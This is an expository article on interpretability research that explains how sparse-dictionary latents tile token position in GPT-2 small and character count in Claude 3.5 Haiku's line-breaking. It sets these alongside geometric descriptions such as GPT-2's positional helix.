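# How dictionary latents divide up token position and character count in transformers

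## What latents, tuning curves and position manifolds are

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, process text as a sequence of short pieces. Predicting the next piece well often depends on position, meaning how far into a document the text has run or how close the current line is to its end. Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside a trained network encode, describe this positional information in two ways. The first is geometric. They average the network's internal vectors at each position and find that the averages trace a smooth curve in a few dimensions. In the second, they train another network to rebuild the same vectors from a few active components out of a large dictionary, and find many components that each respond to one stretch of positions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues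 found ten such components that cover the characters in a line of text in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Because both descriptions start from the same vectors, researchers can measure how much of the curve the components rebuild.

### Tokens and characters

A language model receives text as a sequence of ID numbers rather than letters. Before the model runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, usually words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with its ID from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses each ID to look up a vector, the token's embedding, whose values are learned in training. The ID is unrelated to the token's spelling or length.

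Token position, the index of a token in the sequence, is only a rough guide to how many characters have gone by, because characters per token vary with the text and the tokenizer. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) tested ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text and found the common rule of thumb of about four characters per token too simple. For most models, characters per token varied almost tenfold, from emojis at the low end to code or essays at the high end. Essays had about 25% more characters per token than technical papers. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens in early Llama models and four in the Fuyu model.

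The difference matters in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings, where a newline has to come before the line exceeds that width. Gurnee and colleagues define the character count at a token as the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own. One of their sample texts is the Gettysburg Address, wrapped to a line width of 40. Suppose each word, with the space before it, is one token. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has token positions 1 to 7 and character counts 4, 10, 14, 20, 26, 30 and 34. After "our", the number of characters remaining (line width minus character count) is 6. The next word, "fathers", needs 8 with its space, so the correct next token is a newline.

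The 34, the 40 and the 6 do not appear in the input. Token position is easier. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer. There is no such vector for character count, so a model that breaks lines correctly has to get the length of each token from its embedding and compute the count from the lengths since the last newline.

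Embeddings hold some of this information. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained small classifiers to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. On GPT-2's embeddings, the classifiers reached 75.5% accuracy when the tokens with and without the letter were matched for length, and 79.4% when they were not. Guessing would give 50%. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a classifier benefits from whatever the embedding encodes about length. Part of the spelling information comes from regularities in how the tokenizer splits words, and part comes from related words sharing both letters and meaning. The evidence on length is more direct in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same number of characters and found that the averages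 formed a roughly circular pattern.

### The residual stream, attention heads and neurons

The embedding is the first term in a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every token has its own residual stream vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads the vector through a linear projection, performs a computation, and adds the result to the vector. Each addition stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

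A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from one token to another. If xⱼ is the residual stream at token j, a head adds the following to the stream at token i:

W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V xⱼ

The matrix W_V determines what the head reads, and W_O sets the direction it writes in. The weights Aᵢⱼ determine how much each source token contributes. They are positive and sum to one, and in these models they cover only token i and the tokens before it.

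The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately using units called neurons. In GPT-2, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output direction scaled by the result. Many newer models, including Google's Gemma family, use gated neurons, which have two input directions, g and u. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write a gated neuron's activation as σ(g·x)(u·x), where x is the input vector and σ is a nonlinear function. Because MLPs don't combine information across tokens, any count that runs over a whole line has to pass through attention heads.

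### Sparse autoencoders and their relatives

Single neurons make awkward units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common account is that the network stores more distinct pieces of information than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover those directions. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, an encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

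f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. One entry of f, together with the matching column of D, is a latent. The matching row of E, with its offset, determines when the latent is active. The column of D is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Many papers call latents "features", but McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent" because "feature" also refers to the concepts that researchers think the model itself represents, which may not match the latents.

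The function σ keeps most of f at zero. Early SAEs used the ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The JumpReLU is stricter: it gives each latent a learned positive threshold, sets everything below it to zero and leaves larger values as they are. A third design, TopK, keeps only the K largest entries. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, training minimises a sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

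The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) measures activity, either as the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty) or as the number of active latents (the L0 penalty), and λ sets the trade-off between error and activity. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active at once. Some latents are active far more often than these targets suggest. Here, a dense latent is one that is active on more than 10% of tokens.

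A transcoder uses the same two equations but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). A crosscoder's latents read from and write to several layers at once. In the "weakly causal" version, each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones.

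To check whether a latent's activation depends on position, researchers average it over all tokens at position 1, then at position 2, and so on, and plot the averages. This plot is the latent's tuning curve, a term from neuroscience. A flat curve suggests no link with position, a single bump means the latent is most active in one range of positions, and a steady slope means its activation changes with position without singling out a range. Because the curve shows averages, a low value can come from a latent that fires weakly on every token at that position or strongly on a few of them.

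A family of latents tiles a range when its bumps overlap and together cover the whole range. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use the word for localized latents whose joint activity encodes position along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare such latents to place cells, neurons in animal brains that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In some families the bumps also widen at larger counts, which is called dilation.

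### Position manifolds and principal components

Position can also be described geometrically, without a dictionary. Let μₚ be the average residual stream vector, at some chosen layer, over all tokens at position p. Averaging over many texts cancels most of what varies from token to token, such as the meaning of the current word, and leaves what depends on p. As p increases, μₚ traces out the position manifold. The same procedure works for character count. Gurnee and colleagues computed one average vector for each character count from 1 to 150.

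The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, since a single number, p, picks out any point on it. The subspace it occupies can have more dimensions. A circle takes up two, a coiled spring takes up three, and a curve that keeps twisting can take up many more. Gurnee and colleagues explain why a model might place counts on a curve that bends through a handful of dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together or need vectors of enormously different lengths. A separate perpendicular direction for each count would keep them apart but use up 150 dimensions of the stream. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with far fewer dimensions.

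In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth geometric object, but the measurement yields only a finite list of averages that happen to line up. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term partly out of convention and partly out of hope, and that they take the strict definition as a working assumption.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the subspace. It first subtracts the overall mean μ̄ from every μₚ. The first principal component is the direction along which the averages spread out most, which is the unit vector v that maximizes Σₚ((μₚ − μ̄)·v)². The second is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, and if the first few shares add up to nearly 100%, the curve lies almost entirely in the subspace those components span. For evenly spaced points on a circle, PCA returns two components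 with 50% each, even if the circle sits in a thousand-dimensional space. The number of components therefore gives the dimension of the subspace, but seeing that the points form a one-dimensional loop requires plotting them in order of p.

The curve's twists also show up in cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Nearby positions have high similarity. In several position manifolds, similarity falls below zero as positions get farther apart, then rises again at greater distances, a pattern called ringing.

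### Eight latents on a circle

A small calculation shows how latents can cover a curve, and why the cover is imperfect. Let the position manifold be a circle of radius 1, with the angle as the position. Eight latents sit 45 degrees apart. Each has the unit vector at its own angle as both its encoder row and its decoder direction, and an encoder offset of −cos 45°, or −0.707. With a ReLU, a latent's response to a point on the circle is

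max(0, cos(angle difference) − cos 45°)

Its tuning curve is a bump 90 degrees wide that overlaps half of each neighbour's bump. Between the latents at 0 and 45 degrees, only those two are ever active:

| Point on the circle | Latent at 0° | Latent at 45° | Length of the sum | Direction of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.293 | 0 | 0.293 | 0° |
| 10° | 0.278 | 0.112 | 0.366 | 12.5° |
| 22.5° | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.401 | 22.5° |
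| 35° | 0.112 | 0.278 | 0.366 | 32.5° |
| 45° | 0 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 45° |

A latent fires alone at its own angle, with an activation of 1 − 0.707 = 0.293. Halfway between the angles of two neighbouring latents, both have an activation of cos 22.5° − 0.707 = 0.217. Their decoder directions differ by 45 degrees, so their contributions add up to a vector of length 2 × 0.217 × cos 22.5° = 0.401.

All of these lengths should be 1, and the decoder can multiply every direction by a common scale. A scale of 3.41 gives the right length at the latents' own angles but a length of 1.37 halfway between them. A scale of 2.50 corrects the halfway points but gives 0.73 at the latents' angles. A compromise scale of 2.88 is off by about 0.16 in both places. Separate scales for the eight latents do not help, because each latent fires alone at its own angle, and the length there is right only if its scale is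 3.41. Adding more latents does not help either. With 24 of them 15 degrees apart, and the threshold raised to match, the lengths at the halfway points are 49% too long relative to those at the latents' angles. The rebuilt curve bulges between latents and has a dent at each one. Its direction is also slightly off, by up to about 2.5 degrees, except at the latents and exactly halfway between them. Even so, the eight activations determine the position precisely.

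Fewer latents can also reconstruct the circle exactly. With four latents 90 degrees apart and a threshold of zero, the two that are active at any moment act as coordinates for the point. But an L1 sparsity penalty is lower when the latents are closer together. To reach a point on the unit circle halfway between two decoder directions of length 1, the activations must sum to 1.41 if the directions are 90 degrees apart, 1.08 at 45 degrees and 1.01 at 15 degrees.

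Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed the effect when they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. They showed solutions with 4, 8 and 24 latents. The larger SAEs tiled the circle with narrower, more sparsely active latents and reached a slightly lower total loss. Adding latents continued to reduce the loss until dozens covered the circle.

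The result depends on every point having the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let that distance vary between 0.5 and 2 on higher-dimensional spheres, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension of the subspace. For a circle, that would mean the four-latent solution. The eight latents above illustrate a plausible reason. A point at radius 0.5 never reaches their threshold of 0.707, so none of them fires, while a point at radius 2 activates every latent within 69 degrees. Four latents with no threshold reconstruct both points exactly. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, since a network can represent the same thing with more or less intensity.

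## GPT-2 small: about fifty latents for 128 token positions

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a context window of 1,024 tokens. It is old and weak by current standards, but it suits a first measurement because its position manifold at the input is a table of 1,024 learned vectors that anyone can download and plot. In most models, researchers have to estimate the manifold by averaging activations over many texts.

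### The helix

Yedidia (2023) ran PCA on this table in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*. Three components explain about 90% of the variance, and in those dimensions the positions follow a helix in order. Yedidia left out position 0, which is always an outlier and usually holds a special start-of-text token. The last position, 1023, was also an outlier, for no known reason.

The helix appears across training runs. Yedidia plotted nine GPT-2 models, and all but the largest, GPT-2 XL, have a clear helix. Five of the nine are Stanford's retrainings of GPT-2 on a public dataset. Their helices are less clean, with more loops and less of the variance captured in three dimensions. The helix also explains two earlier observations. A single entry of the position vector, plotted against position, looks roughly like a sine wave, and the cosine similarity between positions rises and falls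 periodically with distance, which is a form of ringing.

In the coordinates of the three components, a perfectly regular helix has the form

(r cos ωp, r sin ωp, cp)

where p is the position, r the radius, ω the angle per token and c the rise per token. Moving k tokens along turns the point by ωk and raises it by ck, whatever the starting position. An attention head that has to look a fixed number of tokens back could therefore apply the same transformation everywhere in the text.

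A straight line also has this property, so the property can't fully explain the shape. One conjecture involves LayerNorm, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP block. If position vectors differed mainly in length, rescaling would remove much of the difference, but on a curve that keeps turning they also differ in direction. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions in three GPT-2 models, and argued that stable lengths could help a model cope with LayerNorm. Yedidia considered the shape unexplained, and nobody seems to have tested these ideas by training models with and without the supposed cause.

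In OpenAI's models, the earliest positions lie farther apart than later ones and stray from the helix. When Yedidia dropped the first 100 positions, the stray end disappeared and the three components accounted for substantially more of the variance. Dropping them hardly changed the fit for the Stanford models. These irregular early positions matter for the SAE discussed below because its training texts were only 128 tokens long.

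Token embeddings lie mostly outside the three dimensions of the helix, so they stay nearly separate from the position embeddings when GPT-2 adds the two together.

### The position part of later layers

After the input, attention heads and MLPs add their own terms, and there is no longer a table to look up. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, recover the position part of each layer by averaging. They write the residual stream vector at position t of text c as

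h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions. The position part, pos(t), is the mean over texts at position t, minus μ. The context part, ctx(c), is the mean over positions within text c, minus μ. The remainder, resid(c,t), includes information about the particular token. The vectors pos(t) form the position manifold, shifted to have mean zero.

Song and Zhong applied this to GPT-2 small on texts of 512 tokens, discarding the first token. They estimated the dimension of the position part by counting the components that stand out from noise. The count was 15 at the input and 9 or 10 in most of the later layers, with an average of 11.4. It is higher than Yedidia's three because a component can stand out from noise and still hold very little variance. They also report the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the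 largest component. At the input it is 2.05, so the largest component holds 1/2.05, or 49%, of the variance.

The position and context parts are also close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages 0.05 in GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors.

Song and Zhong report that the position part has a relative norm averaging 0.84 across layers. This is the size of the position part along the direction where it is largest, divided by the size of the full, centred vectors along the direction where they are largest. It is not a share of variance. If position has a variance of 1 along a single direction, and the rest of the vector has a variance of 0.9 along each of 100 others, the relative norm is 1, although position accounts for only 1/91, or 1.1%, of the total variance. A value near 1 means that position dominates the single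 most variable direction, but it does not show how much variance lies in other directions.

In GPT-2 the relative norm stays above 0.97 from the input to layer 8, then falls to 0.84 at layer 9, 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 after the last layer. The average over layers is much lower in BLOOM (0.30) and Llama 2 (0.14), which supply position inside the attention heads and add no position vector to the stream. But their position parts also have an estimated dimension of about 10.

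Measurements suggest that the later layers of GPT-2 do more than carry the input helix along, even though each layer adds to the stream and rarely erases anything. Song and Zhong found that the average length of the stream vector grows elevenfold between the input and layer 1, and that the new vectors are almost perpendicular to the old ones. If the position part had kept its original size, it would be only a small fraction of the total at layer 1.

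When GPT-2 small processes one token repeated 1,024 times, only the position changes, so subtracting the mean from a later layer's vectors isolates their position part. At layer 2, the resulting vectors form a new helix that differs clearly from the input helix. The early layers write this helix into nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the input helix, with angles of 8, 9 and 10 degrees between the two subspaces.

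Song and Zhong also connect the low dimension to smoothness. Let G be the table of cosine similarities between all pairs of position vectors, for T positions. Their first theorem approximates G by a table Gₖ that uses only the k slowest cosine waves, and bounds the error:

‖G − Gₖ‖ / T ≤ 6 Dₘ / (8k)ᵐ

Dₘ measures how abruptly neighbouring entries of G change, using differences of order m. If similarity changes gradually enough for D₂ to stay moderate, doubling the number of waves cuts the bound to a quarter. In GPT-2, frequencies up to the third account for 95.4% of the squared size of the table, and frequencies up to the tenth account for 99.7%.

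This smoothness seems to come from the training data. A small transformer that Song and Zhong trained only on addition problems had jagged similarities, and ten frequencies accounted for about half of the table. Positions 300 and 301 play much the same role in ordinary text, but in an addition problem, adjacent positions can hold the last digit of a number and the plus sign.

### Neurons that cover ranges of positions

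Some of the model's own neurons also divide position into ranges, with no dictionary involved. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in Meta's OPT models, which have from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and, like GPT-2, add a learned vector for each position. OPT's neurons use a ReLU, so each one is either active or exactly zero. If fₚ is how often a neuron is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall, the mutual information between its activity and position is

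I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores zero. One that is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second scores log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues scored neurons on 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code, kept every neuron above 0.05, and sorted these by how their firing frequency varied with position.

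In the smaller models, the most common type was oscillatory. The clearest of these neurons switch on and off as position increases, at the same positions whatever the text is about. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten of them. Their active ranges are nearly identical apart from a shift, and the shifts are spaced so that the ten neurons together cover every position and none of the neurons is redundant.

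OPT's training did not penalize activity the way SAE training does, so the ten neurons are evidence that a network can tile position by itself and that the pattern is not always a by-product of dictionary learning.

This pattern doesn't appear in every model, though. Voita and colleagues found no oscillatory neurons in OPT models with 6.7 billion parameters or more, where position neurons tend to mark broad regions, such as everything before or after some point. In the 125-million-parameter models they trained themselves, oscillatory neurons were absent after 150,000 training batches but present after 300,000. A version trained without position vectors still developed position neurons, but no oscillatory ones.

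Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of test on GPT-2 medium in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. To find neurons that recur in five copies of the model trained from different random starting weights, they compared activations over 100 million tokens. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons matched neurons in the other copies closely enough to pass their threshold. Position neurons were one of the recurring families. Their response shapes varied, and most of them were in layers 0 to 2.

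The existence of position neurons is a little odd, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues point out. A position neuron's output depends almost entirely on position, so the model could have learned the same output as part of the position vector, without using a neuron. A learned table can hold any function of position, so the oddity remains even if the neuron's role is to give later layers a nonlinear function of position, such as a sharp on-off range.

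### A dictionary for the sum of two vectors

In the summer of 2024, two researchers in an AI safety training programme spent a few days looking for similar responses in an SAE. They chose one from a set that Joseph Bloom had trained on every layer of GPT-2 small. According to Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, it has 24,576 latents with a ReLU and reads the residual stream before layer 0, with a context size of 128. Bloom trained it with an L1 penalty on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, according to *GPT2 Small SAEs*. Within 128 tokens, the SAE explains about 99% of the variance with an average of 12 active latents.

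Before layer 0, no attention head or MLP has done anything yet. Every vector in the stream is one token embedding plus one position vector:

x = tok + pos

This gives the experiment two unusual advantages. First, the right answer is known in advance, because a dictionary that describes its input well ought to have some latents for tokens and others for positions. Second, about 50,000 tokens at 128 positions give only 6.4 million possible inputs, so the researchers could compute the SAE's response to all of them instead of relying on a sample of text.

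They wrote their hypothesis for latent i as

fᵢ(tok + pos) = gᵢ(tok) + hᵢ(pos)

where, for every latent, either gᵢ or hᵢ is zero throughout. Part of this comes for free. If a latent has encoder row e and offset b, its value before the ReLU is

e·tok + e·pos + b

which is always a sum of a token term and a position term. The ReLU breaks the sum, because it cuts off everything below zero and the cut depends on both terms together. A latent can satisfy the hypothesis exactly only if one of the two terms hardly varies. For a position latent, e·tok has to be nearly the same for all 50,000 tokens, so its encoder row must be nearly perpendicular to the differences between token embeddings. The separation between the helix and the token embeddings makes such a row possible, but training still has to find it.

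To test the hypothesis, the researchers varied the position with the token fixed, then varied the token with the position fixed. The token latents and position latents were almost entirely distinct. In a plot of activation against position for a fixed token, the token latents appear as horizontal lines and the position latents as bumps. The position latents also varied little from token to token.

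A stricter test would compute the share of each latent's variance that position explains. If the separation were clean, every share would be close to 0% or 100%. The researchers did not report these shares, so "almost entirely" is not quantified. They also expected the separation to weaken in later layers, where attention mixes the two kinds of information.

### About fifty bumps

To count the position latents, the researchers gave each latent a position score:

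pᵢ = max over pos of [mean over tok of fᵢ(tok, pos)]

The inner mean is the latent's tuning curve, and the score is the height of its peak. The formula doesn't require the curve to vary with position, so a latent that was strongly active on every token at every position would also score highly. The score works because a typical token latent responds to only a few of the 50,000 tokens. If it has an activation of 10 on five tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.001.

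The scores fall off quickly, and only about 50 latents, or 0.2% of the dictionary, have a substantial one. This count is approximate because there is no natural cut-off. For 128 positions, it gives an average of about 2.6 positions per latent, but the bumps overlap and the latents are far from evenly spread.

Before the ReLU, the position latents respond to position in a nearly sinusoidal way, as the helix would lead one to expect. Taking the dot product of an encoder row with the regular helix above gives

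A cos(ωp − φ) + Bp + constant

which is a wave, possibly on a slope. As with the eight latents on a circle, the offset and the ReLU leave only the crest. If the wave has a height of 1 and no slope, and the offset is −0.9, the latent is active for only 14% of each cycle.

Each of the fifty or so latents has a single bump within the 128 positions, but this may be partly due to the short window, which covers only an eighth of GPT-2's 1,024 positions. A sinusoid has many crests, but a short enough window would show only one. Voita and colleagues looked at 2,048 positions and found neurons that switch on in several separate ranges. The latents might do the same over a longer stretch, in which case the pattern of one range per latent would be due as much to the training window as to the latents themselves.

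The latents are concentrated near the start of the text. Each of the first few positions has at least one latent of its own, and some have several. These latents also activate more strongly than the later ones, so they rank highest by position score. Later in the text, neighbouring positions share latents. The allocation follows the geometry of the table, where Yedidia had found that the early positions are spread out. Vectors that lie far apart are harder to rebuild from shared directions, so giving each its own latent reduces the error more.

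### Why there are fewer latents than positions

With 24,576 latents available, the SAE could have given every position its own. The researchers say it didn't because adjacent position vectors are very similar and the sparsity penalty discourages near-duplicate latents. However, an L1 penalty depends on total activation and doesn't directly account for how similar two latents are. Splitting positions finely would just reduce the penalty very little. On the circle, a point halfway between latents 15 degrees apart already incurs a penalty only about 1% larger than a point with its own latent.

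A latent for a single position would also be hard to build. Suppose, for illustration, that the position vectors have length 1 and neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A latent that points along one position's vector needs a threshold of 0.99 to stay at zero for the neighbouring positions, which leaves an activation of only 0.01 at its own position. The encoder would have to multiply that by 100 to reach the required length of 1, and it would multiply everything else by 100 as well. If a token embedding overlapped with the encoder row by just 0.02 before scaling, the latent would have an activation of 2 at a neighbouring position, where the correct value is zero. A broader latent can have a lower threshold and needs less amplification. The same trade-off exists for any closely spaced vectors.

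The frequency of each position, by contrast, favors more latents. Michaud and colleagues worry that SAEs might use latents to tile a common manifold at the expense of rarer features. Every token has a position, and in 128-token texts each position accounts for 0.8% of all tokens, so even a tiny reduction in loss at one position recurs constantly during training. The SAE nevertheless learned only about 50 position latents, which suggests that a finer division would have reduced the loss very little or that training failed to find one.

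The researchers proposed using position at layer 0 to study feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. They predicted that the number of position latents would change in a regular way with dictionary size. Testing this would take little work because the inputs are fully known, but no one appears to have published the counts.

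Even when positions share latents, the ratio of the activations can still indicate the exact position where two bumps overlap, as it does on the circle. GPT-2 also seems to need its position vectors mainly for approximate location. Replacing every run of five or ten consecutive position vectors with their average leaves its output nearly unchanged on simple copying prompts, and the output degrades seriously only with runs of around 50 to 100. The heads that attend to the previous token can get local order from the causal mask instead, because it lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

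### What happens after position 128

GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens, but Bloom's SAE was trained on only the first 128 positions. Beyond those positions, its reconstructions have considerably larger error than a random vector of similar norm would.

Latents for early positions activate again much later in the text, which adds position vectors from the wrong place to the reconstruction. This is probably because their response to position is sinusoidal. It keeps oscillating after position 128, and nothing in training prevented a later peak from crossing the activation threshold.

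The token latents also fail after position 128. Up to that point, their activations are steady for a given token. Later activations are noisy, and latents for unrelated tokens activate too. One latent that normally responds to arrows, such as "->", also activates on the word fragment "leep" when it occurs late in a text. The expression for a latent's value before the ReLU shows how this can happen. Training kept e·pos small for each token latent on the 128 position vectors it used, but did not constrain it on the other 896, and some of those push the sum above zero.

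The failure is large enough to mislead people about how good an SAE is. A standard check replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures the loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Unmodified GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3. With Bloom's layer-1 SAE in place, the loss was 3.33 on texts of up to 128 tokens, but another researcher measured 6.45 for the same SAE on longer texts. Restricting the second evaluation to 128 tokens removed the discrepancy. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 3.6% and 0.16% for the correct token. For layer 7, the loss was 3.45 on the short texts and 4.38 on the longer ones.

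In a broader check, 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText were run through the SAEs at the full context length of 1,024. Reconstruction error and the number of active latents followed reasonable trends up to position 128, then rose steeply. Layers 1 to 4 deteriorated much more than later ones, and the last SAE remained usable to about position 200.

Position vectors seem to help explain the failure in later layers as well as at layer 0. Activations in later layers are at least ten times larger, so the original position vector is a small part of them, but Song and Zhong found that the position part grows along with the rest of the stream and still dominates the stream's most variable direction at layer 8. It then shrinks over the last few layers, which fits the milder failure there. The match is loose, however, and other differences between short and long texts may contribute.

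The researchers played down the practical importance of the failure because newer models rarely use learned position vectors. Many instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention heads compare by an angle proportional to position, so that the comparison depends on the distance between two tokens. This method adds no position vector to the residual stream, so a layer-0 SAE for such a model would have only token embeddings to represent.

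Some evidence supports this expectation. An SAE for Pythia-70M, a small model with rotary encoding, did not break down on texts longer than those it was trained on. But the encoding may not be the reason, because the Pythia SAE was also trained on texts of varying length up to 128 tokens, while Bloom's was trained on a fixed context of 128. Position can also still reach the later layers of a model with rotary encoding. Attention heads can compute it and write it to the residual stream, as they evidently do in Llama 2, where Song and Zhong still found a smooth position part.

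Training on longer texts would be the obvious remedy for GPT-2, and the researchers thought a small amount of further training might be enough. A simpler alternative is available at layer 0, where the position vectors are known exactly and can be subtracted before the SAE processes the stream, then added back afterwards. The dictionary would then only need to represent tokens, and the helix would stay intact instead of being split among fifty latents.

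### Limits and later evidence

All the latent results come from a few days' work on one SAE, at one layer of a model from 2019. That layer is the easiest case because token and position have not yet interacted. The researchers did not alter the position latents to see whether GPT-2's predictions changed. They plotted the fifty or so decoder directions beside the position vectors but did not measure how much of the helix those directions recover.

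They were cautious about how well the latents work as an explanation. Each latent has a simple and accurate label, such as "positions 40 to 46", but a list of fifty labels doesn't show that the positions form a helix. That information lies in the angles between the decoder directions, and a large matrix of numbers is hard to call an explanation. In 2026, Bhalla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about latents that each respond to one region of the curve a model uses for days of the week. They argue that only the group as a whole carries the geometry. TopK SAEs tended to divide the space into regions by angle, and L1 SAEs by flat boundaries.

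No later study seems to have repeated the count of fifty. Position latents also appear at layer 6 of GPT-2, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) likens some latents in Gemma 2 to the earlier position neurons, but neither result shows how finely a dictionary divides the input helix.

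## Claude 3.5 Haiku: ten latents for the characters in a line

GPT-2 receives token position as part of its input, but a model has to compute character count. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the count when it breaks lines in fixed-width text. They published the work online in October 2025 and an archival version in January 2026.

### The line-breaking task

The main example is a pair of prompts about chemical elements, wrapped to a line width of 50 characters. In both, the unfinished last line ends with "also called" at a character count of 42, which leaves 8 characters. If the prompt gives the atomic number as 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it needs 4 characters including its space. If the number is 13, the next word is "aluminum", which needs 9, so the correct next token is a newline. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79 there.

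The prompts never state the line width, so the model has to infer it from earlier line breaks. Each break shows that one word fitted and the next did not. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would bring it to 53, so the width is between 49 and 52. The second line, with 47 characters, doesn't narrow this down. "Aluminum" would fit at a width of 51 or 52, so some doubt about the newline is reasonable. Gurnee and colleagues did not try to determine how close the model comes to the best possible inference.

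The systematic measurements use a synthetic dataset of varied prose, with the original newlines removed and new ones placed at the last word boundary within k characters, for k = 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150. Every token then has a known character count, line width and number of characters remaining, and the same count occurs at many widths. A count of 30, for example, can occur in lines of 25 different widths. Count and width are harder to separate at the top of the range, where a count of 140 occurs only at widths of 140, 145 and 150, always within 10 characters of the limit. A latent that is active only at the highest counts could therefore be responding to the count, the width or the approach of the limit.

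On 200 prose passages wrapped to widths from 20 to 140 characters, Haiku puts newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line, whatever the width. It could not do so in the first line, which contains no information about the width. Some errors would remain even with a perfect count, because the model can be wrong about which word comes next.

Many language models can predict newlines in fixed-width text. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that sorted the predictions of a model with only 70 million parameters into 400 clusters and found one for these newlines. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a reproduction on publicly available models, reports that several modern model families predict them reliably, while even the largest version of GPT-2 does so poorly.

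### From newline latents to character counts

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism without a dictionary. They trained probes, simple models that predict a quantity from the residual stream, and swapped activations between prompts. This went poorly because they did not yet know what to look for. Some of their probes targeted a mixture of current position and line width, which the model does not represent cleanly. They also did not expect the model to represent line width only at the newline tokens.

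They made progress with an attribution graph, a diagram of a single prediction. Its nodes are active latents, and its edges show how strongly one latent raises or lowers another. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, latents for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current line activate latents for the distance to the limit. The distance latents combine with latents for the planned word, "aluminum", to activate latents that predict a newline.

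On the word "called", two of the active latents seemed to respond to character counts of about 35–55 and 45–65. The true count is 42, just below the second range, so these ranges are only rough. The model's own estimate is also imprecise. Probes that Gurnee and colleagues later trained to read the count from the residual stream after layer 1 were typically off by about 5 characters.

At first, though, the researchers could not tell what these latents represented. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. Here, they found dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to newlines or line-broken text, with no obvious differences among them. A latent for 35–55 characters and one for 45–65 are both active partway through wrapped lines, sometimes on the same tokens, and the words there have nothing else in common. To tell them apart, a reader would have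 to count the characters in every example. Even then, if most examples came from documents with similar line widths, a latent for 40 characters used would look much like one for 40 characters left.

The rewrapped prose made the differences measurable. The researchers used a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million latents as their dictionary and computed each latent's tuning curve over character counts. Ten latents had curves that were smooth and varied strongly.

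Unlike the peak height used to score GPT-2's position latents, the variation criterion excludes latents that are equally active at every count. The smoothness criterion favours latents that form a regular family. It could exclude a latent that depends on the count only in some kinds of line, because that latent's average could be weak or irregular. Gurnee and colleagues state no numerical cut-off for either property, so the number ten, like the fifty in GPT-2, depends partly on judgement.

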